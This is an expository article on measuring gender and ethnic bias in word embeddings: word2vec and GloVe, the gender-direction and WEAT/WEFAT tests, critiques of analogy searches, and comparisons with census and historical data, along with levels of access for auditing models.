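# Biased associations in word embeddings and the auditing of models whose internal associations cannot be read

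## What word embeddings are and why their associations are hard to read

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector. A computer program learns these numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Word embeddings became a standard part of language software in the 2010s, and the large language models that followed still begin by turning text into vectors.

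From 2016, researchers showed that the vectors also carry stereotypes. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found that vectors trained on ordinary web text associated women with the arts rather than with science. Anyone could download the vectors and look at every number in them, but it was still hard to tell what such a system had learned, whether software built on it used what it had learned, and whether an attempted repair had worked. The same questions now arise for language models, which are far larger and whose owners often keep the numbers private.

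### From word counts to vectors

The methods rest on an old idea in linguistics that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose a program goes through a text and, for each word, counts the words that appear within four words on either side. The counts below come from Arundel Notes' *Vector Semantics (Jurafsky Martin)*, a set of study notes on a standard textbook.

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
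|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is already a crude word vector. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. On these three columns, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" have one of 0.018. "Cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine above 0.999, even though "cherry" appears near "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does. The formula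 divides by length because common words have long vectors, and their frequency would otherwise dominate the comparison.

A full table of this kind has a column for every word in the vocabulary, and most of its cells are zero. Embedding methods compress it to a few hundred numbers per word. Much of the early research on bias used vectors from two of these methods, word2vec and GloVe.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the word2vec methods, developed at Google. One of these, skip-gram, learns to predict the words around a given word, without being given any definitions. The other, continuous bag-of-words, predicts the middle word from its neighbours. In the popular later version of skip-gram, every word starts with random numbers, and the program keeps one vector for the word itself and another for the word as context.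 Training slightly adjusts the numbers to raise the dot product of one word's own vector and another's context vector when the two words occur together in the text, and to lower it for pairs that the program draws at random.

GloVe, developed at Stanford by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), learns word vectors from counts of how often words appear near each other. Their worked example compares "ice" with "steam" in a text of 6 billion words and punctuation marks. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which is related to both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which is related to neither. So the ratio is far from 1 for words that distinguish "ice" from "steam" and close to 1 for words that don't. GloVe fits the dot product of a word and a context word, plus a correction term for each, to the logarithm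 of their co-occurrence count. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" reflects these ratios. The fit gives less weight to pairs that co-occur fewer than 100 times, because low counts are noisy.

The two methods are closer than they look. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that skip-gram implicitly factorizes a table of co-occurrence statistics, meaning that it finds two smaller tables whose product approximates the large one. Each cell of the large table holds the pointwise mutual information of a word w and a context c, less a constant:

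PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

This is positive when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and negative when they do so less often. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) explains that GloVe does the same with a table of logarithms of counts. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough to rebuild the whole table, and in practice they are not. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 terms gives a table of about 36 billion cells, which they compressed into vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers each. An embedding is therefore a lossy summary of which words appear near each other.

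### Arithmetic with words

Mikolov and colleagues made word vectors famous by using arithmetic on them to solve analogies. They subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and searched for the word whose vector was closest to the result by cosine similarity. That word was "queen". The same procedure turns "biggest" − "big" + "small" into "smallest". On a test of 19,544 such questions, the best GloVe vectors gave exactly the expected word 75% of the time. The search skips the words in the question, so "king" can never be the answer, even if its vector is the closest. In 2016 researchers found that the same arithmetic gave "homemaker" as the female counterpart of a male "computer programmer".

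Researchers are still studying why the sums work. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose treating each word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, each of which affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The effects then multiply in the probabilities and add in the logarithms, and the analogies hold exactly in this idealized model. Their account also has to explain the odd earlier finding that the analogies survive when experimenters delete from the text the word pairs that exemplify them, such as man–woman and king–queen. The difference between "man" and "woman" seems to rest on how both relate to the rest of the vocabulary, so editing a few sentences probably won't remove it.

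### Open to view and still unreadable

A typical embedding gives each word 300 numbers. In general, no single number has a meaning of its own, such as how feminine a word is. Zobnin (2017) explains why in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. The similarities between words depend on the angles between their vectors, and rotating the whole table doesn't change those angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which changes all four numbers but leaves the cosine at 0.8. Training does not favor any rotation and starts from random numbers, so each run leaves the table in an arbitrary orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) illustrates. The 41st number for "nurse" in one run is therefore unrelated to the 41st in another run on the same text.

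In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could interpret individual dimensions of word embeddings. They showed online workers the four words that scored highest on one of the 300 dimensions, mixed with an intruder that scored low on it, and asked them to spot the odd one out. The workers' majority choice was right 22.97% of the time for GloVe and 26.08% for word2vec, compared with 20% for guessing. In GloVe, the top words on one of the dimensions where "mathematics" scored most strongly were "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

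A good choice of coordinates can make some of the meaning in these tables readable. When Subramanian and colleagues converted the same vectors into longer ones made up mostly of zeros, the workers found the intruder 68% of the time for GloVe and 75% for word2vec. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, got readable axes by rescaling the table and then rotating it until its dimensions were as statistically independent as possible. "Ferrari" was then roughly a [cars] axis plus an [italian] axis, and similar axes appeared in separately trained embeddings for seven languages.

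People still have to know which associations to look for. An axis for cars doesn't show where "nurse" stands in relation to "she" and "he". To find that out, someone has to suspect an association, choose words to represent it and compute the cosines. Even then, a single cosine shows little, because similarities between word vectors "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation", as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write. Cosines are informative only when compared, to show that a word is nearer to some words than to others.

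### When the owner withholds the numbers

GloVe's code and vectors are public, but the vectors are still hard to read. Secrecy is a separate obstacle, which a company creates by keeping its model's numbers private and could remove by granting access. Most audits of current models face both obstacles, so it helps to be exact about what an auditor can access.

An auditor with black-box access, the lowest level, can only send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to crash-testing a car. An auditor who can also see output probabilities learns more, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word before it produces one. If the model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she", the probabilities show whether "he" was almost as likely or very unlikely. White-box access covers the weights, which are the learned numbers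 that define the model, and the activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes at its inner layers while it processes an input. An auditor who has the weights can also compute the probabilities and outputs, so up to this point each level includes the one below.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) places training data outside that ladder, under "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. With the training text, an auditor can count how often "nurse" occurs near "she" instead of having to infer it from the weights.

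Writers use the label "grey-box" for different things. In the 2024 paper it means a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as probabilities or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights. In that scheme, the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner, and an outside regulator typically starts with black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly limited access for outside evaluators of the most advanced models, who often see only outputs and get days rather than weeks to do the work.

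### Encoded, used, stated

Saying that a model "knows" a stereotype can mean at least three things. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to rank applicants for a nursing job, and the stereotype is that nurses are women.

A model may encode an association, meaning that someone can recover it from the model's numbers. In a word embedding, the test is whether "nurse" has a higher cosine similarity with "she" than with "he". In a language model, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as gender from the activations. The model may also use the association, so that it affects what the model does. For example, it may rank an application lower when "Michael" replaces "Emily" and everything else stays the same. The model may also state the association, for example by answering yes when asked whether women make better nurses.

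A model can know something in one of these senses without knowing it in another. It could encode the link between nurses and women and still rank applicants only on their licences and experience. It could also output that sex doesn't matter while marking Michael down for being a man, and an auditor who relied on its answers would then clear a tool that discriminates. An embedding can know things only in the encoded sense, because it is a table and doesn't rank applicants or answer questions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put the verb in quotation marks when they wrote that GloVe "knows" flowers to be more pleasant than insects.

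### Bias as association and bias as harm

"Bias" is similarly ambiguous. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain that in machine learning it can mean prior information, which any system needs in order to learn. In that sense, the link between flowers and pleasantness is a bias, but nobody objects to it. They reserve "prejudice" for harmful biases, and argue that only their consequences distinguish them from other biases. An algorithm given only the numbers cannot tell which biases are harmful.

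That seems right, and it favours using "bias" narrowly, to mean a systematic association, or a systematic shift in decisions, tied to an attribute such as gender or race. Whether a bias is unfair or harmful is a separate judgement, which can differ between uses. Most nurses are women, so an embedding that places "nurse" near "she" reflects a fact about the workforce, and a researcher studying occupations might want it to. In the hospital's ranking tool, the same association could keep a qualified man from getting the job.

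Caliskan-Islam and colleagues decided which associations to look for by using the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant words. People are much faster with the first pairing, and the psychologists treated the difference in reaction time as a measure of how strongly people associate the concepts. The flower and insect test, with 32 participants, gave an effect size of 1.35, where 0.8 is considered large. In a version with names, 26 participants found it easier to pair pleasant words with European American names than with African American names, with an effect size of 1.17.

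Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) by replacing the reaction times of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with cosine similarity. The parallel is loose, because the IAT measures one person at a time, whereas an embedding pools the writing of a great many people, with no way to see how they differ. Psychologists also disagree over how well a person's IAT score predicts what that person will do.

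## Measuring association inside the vectors

Two teams published ways to measure such associations in the summer of 2016. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender and measured how far other words lie along it. The other method, WEAT, compares whole lists of words. Both methods rely on people to pick the right words, and a third team later tried to automate most of that choice.

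### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding of Google News articles. Professional journalists wrote many of the articles, which gave some reason to hope for little bias. The researchers kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1, so that the cosine between two word vectors equals their dot product.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" starts with a single pair of words. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and the dot product of an occupation's vector with that direction shows how far the occupation leans towards either word. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian leaned furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher furthest towards "he". For each occupation, ten crowd workers in the United States judged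 whether it was stereotypically female, male or neutral. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions in the embedding, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The team then repeated the measurement on GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl. The two embeddings ordered the occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to word2vec or to news writing.

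Counting how often a job appears next to "male" or "female" can misrepresent its associations. "Male nurse" is several times as frequent in text as "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mostly when it is unexpected, so a simple count would make nursing look like a man's job. The vector for "nurse" draws on all the contexts in which the word appears, and it is closer to "female" than to "male".

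A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for measurement because words can have other meanings. "Man" can also be an exclamation, a verb (to man the station) or a term for humanity. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son) and one of first names (Mary–John). The other four are female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". For each pair, they then classified these words by which half of the pair they were closer to. The classifications matched the crowd's answers for 75% to 93% of the words, depending on the pair.

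The two words in each pair differ in more than gender, so the ten difference vectors are not all parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore computed the vectors' first principal component, the single direction that accounts for as much of the variation among them as possible. It explained most of the variance, and far more than the second component did. For ten random vectors, the share explained falls gradually from one component to the next. They took this first component, g, as the gender direction. They also edited the vectors for "nurse" and other supposedly neutral words by removing the part that lies along g.

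### Direct and indirect bias

With a gender direction in hand, the team could define a score for a whole set of words N that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over the words w in N, and |N| is the number of words. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Suppose three occupations have cosines of 0.30, −0.20 and 0.01 with g. With c = 1, the score is the average size of the cosines, 0.17. With c = 0, it is 1, the maximum, because every word that isn't at right angles to g counts in full. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0, the strict setting, for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

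For 327 occupations and c = 1, the score was 0.08. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" describes this as confirming that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. It's hard to tell from the number alone whether the component is substantial. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, nearly a right angle, but two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.05. Real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so the right baseline could be higher. The score also ignores the sign of each cosine, so it would be the same if every occupation leaned towards men.

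Someone also has to decide which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched a dictionary for definitions that mention words such as "woman" or "husband", and picked 218 gender-specific words from the results by hand, including "handyman", "ballerina" and "beard". They treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral, apart from further gender-specific words that a classifier found in the full embedding. They counted doubtful words as neutral, including "vest", even though its dictionary definition describes a men's undergarment. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

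DirectBias misses a further effect. Suppose that someone deleted "she", "he" and every other gendered word from the embedding. "Receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because all three words carry some gender. To measure this indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each vector into a part along g and a remainder at right angles to it, which they write as w⊥. The gender component of the similarity between two words w and v is then:

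β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| × |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

β is the share of the similarity that disappears when the gender direction g is removed and the remainders are scaled back to length 1. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.30 with each other, and cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with g. The gender parts contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the dot product, which leaves 0.10. Rescaling raises this to about 0.126. The similarity has fallen from 0.30 to 0.126, so β is 58%.

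Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the occupations along the line from "football" to "softball" and computed β for those at either end.

| Nearest "softball" | β | Nearest "football" | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% | footballer | 2% |
| bookkeeper | 20% | businessman | 31% |
| receptionist | 67% | pundit | 10% |
| registered nurse | 29% | maestro | 42% |
| waitress | 35% | cleric | 2% |

The figures for "pitcher" and "footballer" make sense, since those words are close to their sports for reasons unrelated to gender. The result for "receptionist" is striking because two thirds of its similarity to "softball" comes from the gender direction. "Waitress" is less informative, since it is on the team's list of words that are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that there is no independent measure of how much of a similarity is due to gender, so nobody can check whether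 67% is right. The figure also depends on the assumption that g captures all of gender.

### Analogies, and a flaw in the usual search

Crowd workers can't judge a cosine, but they can judge an analogy. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore wrote a program that takes only the words "she" and "he" and generates pairs x and y such that she is to x as he is to y. It gives every pair of words in the vocabulary a score:

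S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores highly if the difference between its words is nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The threshold δ keeps the two words close in meaning. Without it, "her" would score highest for almost every x because it is much more feminine than most words. The team set δ to 1, which limits the angle between vectors of length 1 to at most 60 degrees.

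Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The team counted 72 pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 as stereotyped. All ten workers called midwife–doctor a stereotype, and nine said the same of sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. Many pairs, such as practicality–durability, were neither.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say they counted a pair as a stereotype if at least five of the ten workers judged it to be one. But the ratings in the appendix to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* show 38 pairs with at least five votes for "stereotype" and 29 with at least six, so the published count of 29 seems to use the stricter cut-off. The instructions to the workers also gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, which may have raised the votes for the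 medical pairs. Even so, the program found pairs that many Americans recognized as stereotypes, and nobody had to suggest carpentry or sewing to it.

The analogy in the paper's title came from the older search, which starts from three words and looks for a fourth. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, criticize how researchers have used this search. Because it never returns a word from the question, someone who enters "man is to doctor as woman is to" can't get "doctor" back, although that is arguably the unbiased answer. It is therefore unfair to call the embedding biased for giving a different word.

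When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction, which had ruled out the neutral answer, the search did return "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". This doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. The word nearest to the result of the arithmetic is often the word it started from, so the unrestricted search gives the neutral answer even where it is wrong. It answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and removing the restriction lowers accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies from 71% to 21%.

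It can also be unclear what an answer means. With the restriction in place, "man is to doctor as woman is to" gives "gynecologist", with "obstetrician" and "midwife" also in the top ten. The search may be finding doctors who treat women rather than jobs that women do. In support of that reading, Nissim and colleagues found that "man is to doctor as dog is to" gives "veterinarian".

The program that generated the 150 pairs also can't pair a word with itself, because the difference between the vectors would be zero and so would the score. But this restriction matters much less here, because the program looks for pairs of different words separated along the she–he direction, rather than for a female counterpart to a given word such as "doctor". Nurse–surgeon is such a pair whether or not surgeon–surgeon is allowed. Nissim and colleagues agree that this method leaves less room for subjective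 choices.

Their objection to the generator is that its settings affect the results. They fixed "doctor" as the male word, used man and woman as the seed pair, and varied the threshold δ and the number of words the program could choose from:

| Vocabulary | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
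| all words | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 and started from the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist" (ranked 51,839th) and "computer programmer" (57,255th). No list of correct answers exists for tuning such settings. With the limits lifted, the same formula gave "schoolteacher" as the female counterpart of a male computer programmer, which is milder than "homemaker" but still fits a stereotype.

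People also choose which analogies to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper in which Manzini and colleagues reported that an embedding completes "black is to criminal as caucasian is to" with "police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the query, and the embedding had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had picked "police" by looking through a list of top answers for biased ones. Because this method can appear to confirm a hypothesis even when the query is reversed, its results are poor evidence for that hypothesis. Single analogies are best treated as illustrations, and evidence of bias in embeddings has to come from measures that use many words at once.

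### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures associations between words using their vectors. It comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), published in *Science* after a 2016 preprint that lists the first author as Caliskan-Islam. The test needs four lists of words. Two lists, X and Y, hold the target words, such as male names and female names, and must be of equal length. The other two, A and B, hold the attribute words, such as career words and family words.

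The first step is to compute an association score for each target word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.22 with the family words, its score is 0.08. A positive score means that the name is closer to career than to family. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and takes the difference:

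s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

A permutation test then estimates how easily such a difference could arise by chance. The idea is that if the two lists did not really differ, it wouldn't matter which target words were in which list. So the program pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a value at least as large as the real one. (The article's prose speaks of permuting the attribute words, but its formula reshuffles the target words.)

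The last quantity is the effect size, which describes how far apart the two lists are:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all target words

An invented example with two names in each list shows how these fit together. Suppose that "John" and "Paul" have association scores of 0.08 and 0.05, and "Amy" and "Lisa" have scores of −0.04 and −0.06. The test statistic is 0.13 − (−0.10) = 0.23. The two means are 0.065 and −0.05, so they differ by 0.115. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.0589 if one divides by four, as for a whole population, and the effect size is 0.115 / 0.0589 = 1.95. (Dividing by three, as for a sample, would give 1.69.)

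The effect size of 1.95 is close to 2, the largest possible value with the population formula, but it is not statistically significant. Four names can be split into two pairs in only six ways, which give test statistics of 0.23, 0.05, 0.01, −0.01, −0.05 and −0.23. The real split gives the largest value, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the lowest p-value possible with four names, so no set of scores could reach the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With eight names in each list, there are 12,870 splits, and the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

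The example also shows that the effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the associations are. If every score were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and the effect size would still be 1.95.

### Results, and why the human scores are not a yardstick

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from published IATs, mostly unchanged, which kept them from picking words to suit the result. They later repeated the tests on the Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. The table gives the effect sizes reported in the *Science* version of the paper, with the approximate number of human participants in brackets.

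| Target words | Attribute words | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
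| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 (43,000) | 1.21 | −0.08 |

In GloVe, every association ran in the same direction as in people, and every one was statistically significant. Caliskan and colleagues wrote in their preprint that all the tests on word2vec also gave significant and large effects. The supplement to the *Science* article corrects this. The test of young and old people's names found no significant effect, and the effect for European American and African American names was only 0.58, which is medium by the usual convention. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the news collection is much smaller than the web crawl, so uncommon names appear in it less often and their vectors are noisier. This explanation is plausible,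 but it means that a weak result for a group may only show that the group's names are rare in the text.

The human and GloVe effect sizes can't be compared directly, as Caliskan and colleagues themselves point out. GloVe's 1.81 is about 2.5 times the human 0.72, but this doesn't mean that GloVe associates men with careers two and a half times as strongly as people do. The subjects of an IAT are people, while the "subjects" of WEAT are words. The standard deviation in the WEAT formula therefore describes how much sixteen names differ from one another, whereas the human figure comes from the responses of some 39,000 participants. The WEAT effect size also has an upper limit of 2, which the human one doesn't. The p-values differ in the same way, because an IAT becomes more sensitive with more participants and WEAT with more target words. The direction of each association can be compared, and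 here the agreement is impressive.

The choice of words still matters, even when psychologists made it. The list of unpleasant words in the original test of names includes "jail" and "poverty". An embedding might place African American names near those words because news reports and web pages describe real inequalities, not because the names appear in hostile contexts. Caliskan and colleagues also ran a version with names from a well-known résumé experiment. The effect size in GloVe was 1.50 with the original attribute words and 1.28 with a shorter list, which had words such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful" but neither "jail" nor "poverty". So those two words don't explain the result, though the association could still reflect the tone of reports about poverty and crime.

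The team also checked how closely the two embeddings agree on the gender of occupations. The correlation was 0.88, or 0.86 by rank, close to the 0.81 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with a different measure.

### Letting a program choose the tests

Copying word lists from psychology limits WEAT to stereotypes that psychologists have already studied. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) give the example of an American researcher who doesn't think to test for caste, and so never notices what an embedding associates with certain Indian surnames. They designed a program that finds the groups and the words automatically, starting from an embedding and a long list of first names from US birth records.

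The program first removes names that are mainly used in other ways, such as "May" and "Virginia". It then sorts the remaining names into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors. In the same way, it sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, which cover topics such as food, jobs and sports. Within each category, it assigns every word to the nearest group of names and keeps the three words most distinctive of each group. To score a group, it subtracts the average over all groups from the group's average name vector. It also subtracts the category's average vector from the average of the three words, then takes the dot product of the two differences. For two groups of equal size, this kind of score is proportional to the WEAT statistic.

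An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the program picked the words to fit the names, so they would seem to fit even in an embedding where names and words were unrelated. Swinger and colleagues therefore rotate the name vectors at random and leave the word vectors in place. This preserves the angles among the names, so the groups stay intact, but randomizes how the names line up with the words. The program repeats the whole selection after each of 10,000 rotations and counts how often the score is at least as high as the score from the original vectors. It then applies a standard correction for running hundreds of tests, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the associations it reports.

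With 12 groups and 64 categories, there are 768 possible associations. The program found 235 significant ones in word2vec, 160 in fastText (another public embedding) and 442 in GloVe. In word2vec, it linked a largely Hispanic group of names, including Miguel and Violeta, to the food words "tortillas", "salsa" and "tequila", but also to "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported". It linked a group of mostly older women's names, including Janice and Jeanette, to "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman". Another group was Israeli names such as Yael and Shai, which a researcher studying American stereotypes might not have thought to include.

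To check whether these associations match stereotypes in society, Swinger and colleagues showed crowd workers the groups of names and the sets of three words, and asked which words people would stereotypically link to which group. This is better than asking whether a given link is a stereotype, because people can justify almost any link once they have seen it. Workers chose from about eight groups on average, so a guess would be right about one time in eight. Their most common choice matched the program's 72% of the time for word2vec, 80% for fastText and 48% for GloVe. These figures cover only the 12 highest-ranked tests for each embedding. Workers also had to pass an exam on which names belonged to which group, and only 37% of attempts passed, so the results describe people who already knew the names well.

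The method is also relevant to indirect bias. Deleting names from a set of job applications may not remove the bias, because other words can stand in for them. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". An applicant's college sport could therefore affect which job a program rates as suitable. Swinger and colleagues took every combination of two name groups and two categories with significant associations, and checked whether the words in one category lined up with the words in the other as the names would predict. They did in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the embedding. Any alignment above zero counted, however weak, so these percentages measure how common such links are, not how strong.

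Swinger and colleagues suggest that if their program finds no biases in an embedding, this is evidence that there are none, but their own results are a reason for caution. No group of first names corresponded to Asian Americans, no matter how many groups they asked for, perhaps because many Asian American parents choose names that are common among other Americans. When the team used surnames instead, a largely Asian group appeared, with names such as Yu, Feng and Nakamura.

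## Comparing the scores with census data, surveys and historical texts

WEAT and the gender direction compare vectors only with other vectors, so they can't show whether an association corresponds to anything outside the embedding. Researchers have therefore compared the scores with employment records, old surveys and the judgements of people who read the same texts. Many of the scores match these sources, but it is often unclear whether they reflect actual employment or prejudice. Writers can link nurses with women by reporting who works as a nurse or by repeating a prejudice about who should.

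### Jobs and first names

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed a second test for such comparisons, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It takes a single list of target words, such as occupations, and a fact about each one, such as the percentage of its workers who are women. The score for a word w is:

s(w, A, B) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

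A holds eight female terms and B holds eight male terms. The top of the fraction is the WEAT score for a single word, which is its mean cosine with A minus its mean cosine with B. Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.40 and 0.36 with two female terms, and 0.24 and 0.20 with two male terms. The means differ by 0.16 and the four cosines have a standard deviation of 0.0825, so dividing gives a score of 1.94. A linear regression then tests whether the scores predict the facts.

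The team took the share of women in each occupation from US labour statistics for 2015. GloVe has vectors only for single words, so they shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they couldn't shorten. For 50 occupations, the correlation between the scores and the percentage of women was 0.90. They also tested 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Taylor and Jordan, after removing names that are also ordinary words, such as "Will". The correlation between the scores and the percentage of women among people with each name was 0.84. They suggest this figure is lower because the name data came from the 1990 census.

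Bolukbasi and colleagues had instead compared occupations' gender scores with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes, and found a rank correlation of 0.51. The gap between this and the 0.90 correlation with employment doesn't show that embeddings follow employment more closely than stereotypes, because the two teams used different vectors, occupations and kinds of correlation. A fair comparison needs employment figures and stereotype ratings for the same occupations, which a later study of historical text provided.

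### A century of American English

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained them on books and a historical collection of American English. For recent text, Garg and colleagues used the Google News vectors. They averaged the vectors of the male terms into one vector, m, and those of the female terms into another, f. The score for a list of words is then the average of:

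|w − m| − |w − f|

The score is the word's distance from the male vector minus its distance from the female one, so a positive score means the word is closer to the female terms. The article's text reverses the subtraction, which doesn't fit the signs of its results. For ethnic groups, the team used common surnames. They had to leave out Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

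The table gives r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other. It is the square of the correlation, so the WEFAT correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an r² of 0.81.

| What the scores were compared with | Text | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | Google News | 0.499 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | Google News | 0.279 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | Google News | 0.065 |
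| Women's share of occupations, decade by decade | Historical | 0.123 or more |
| Gender ratings of 230 adjectives, 1977 and 1990 | Historical | 0.095 or more |
| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933, 1951 and 1969 | Historical | 0.146 |
| Change in those stereotypes, 1933 to 1969 | Historical | 0.472 |

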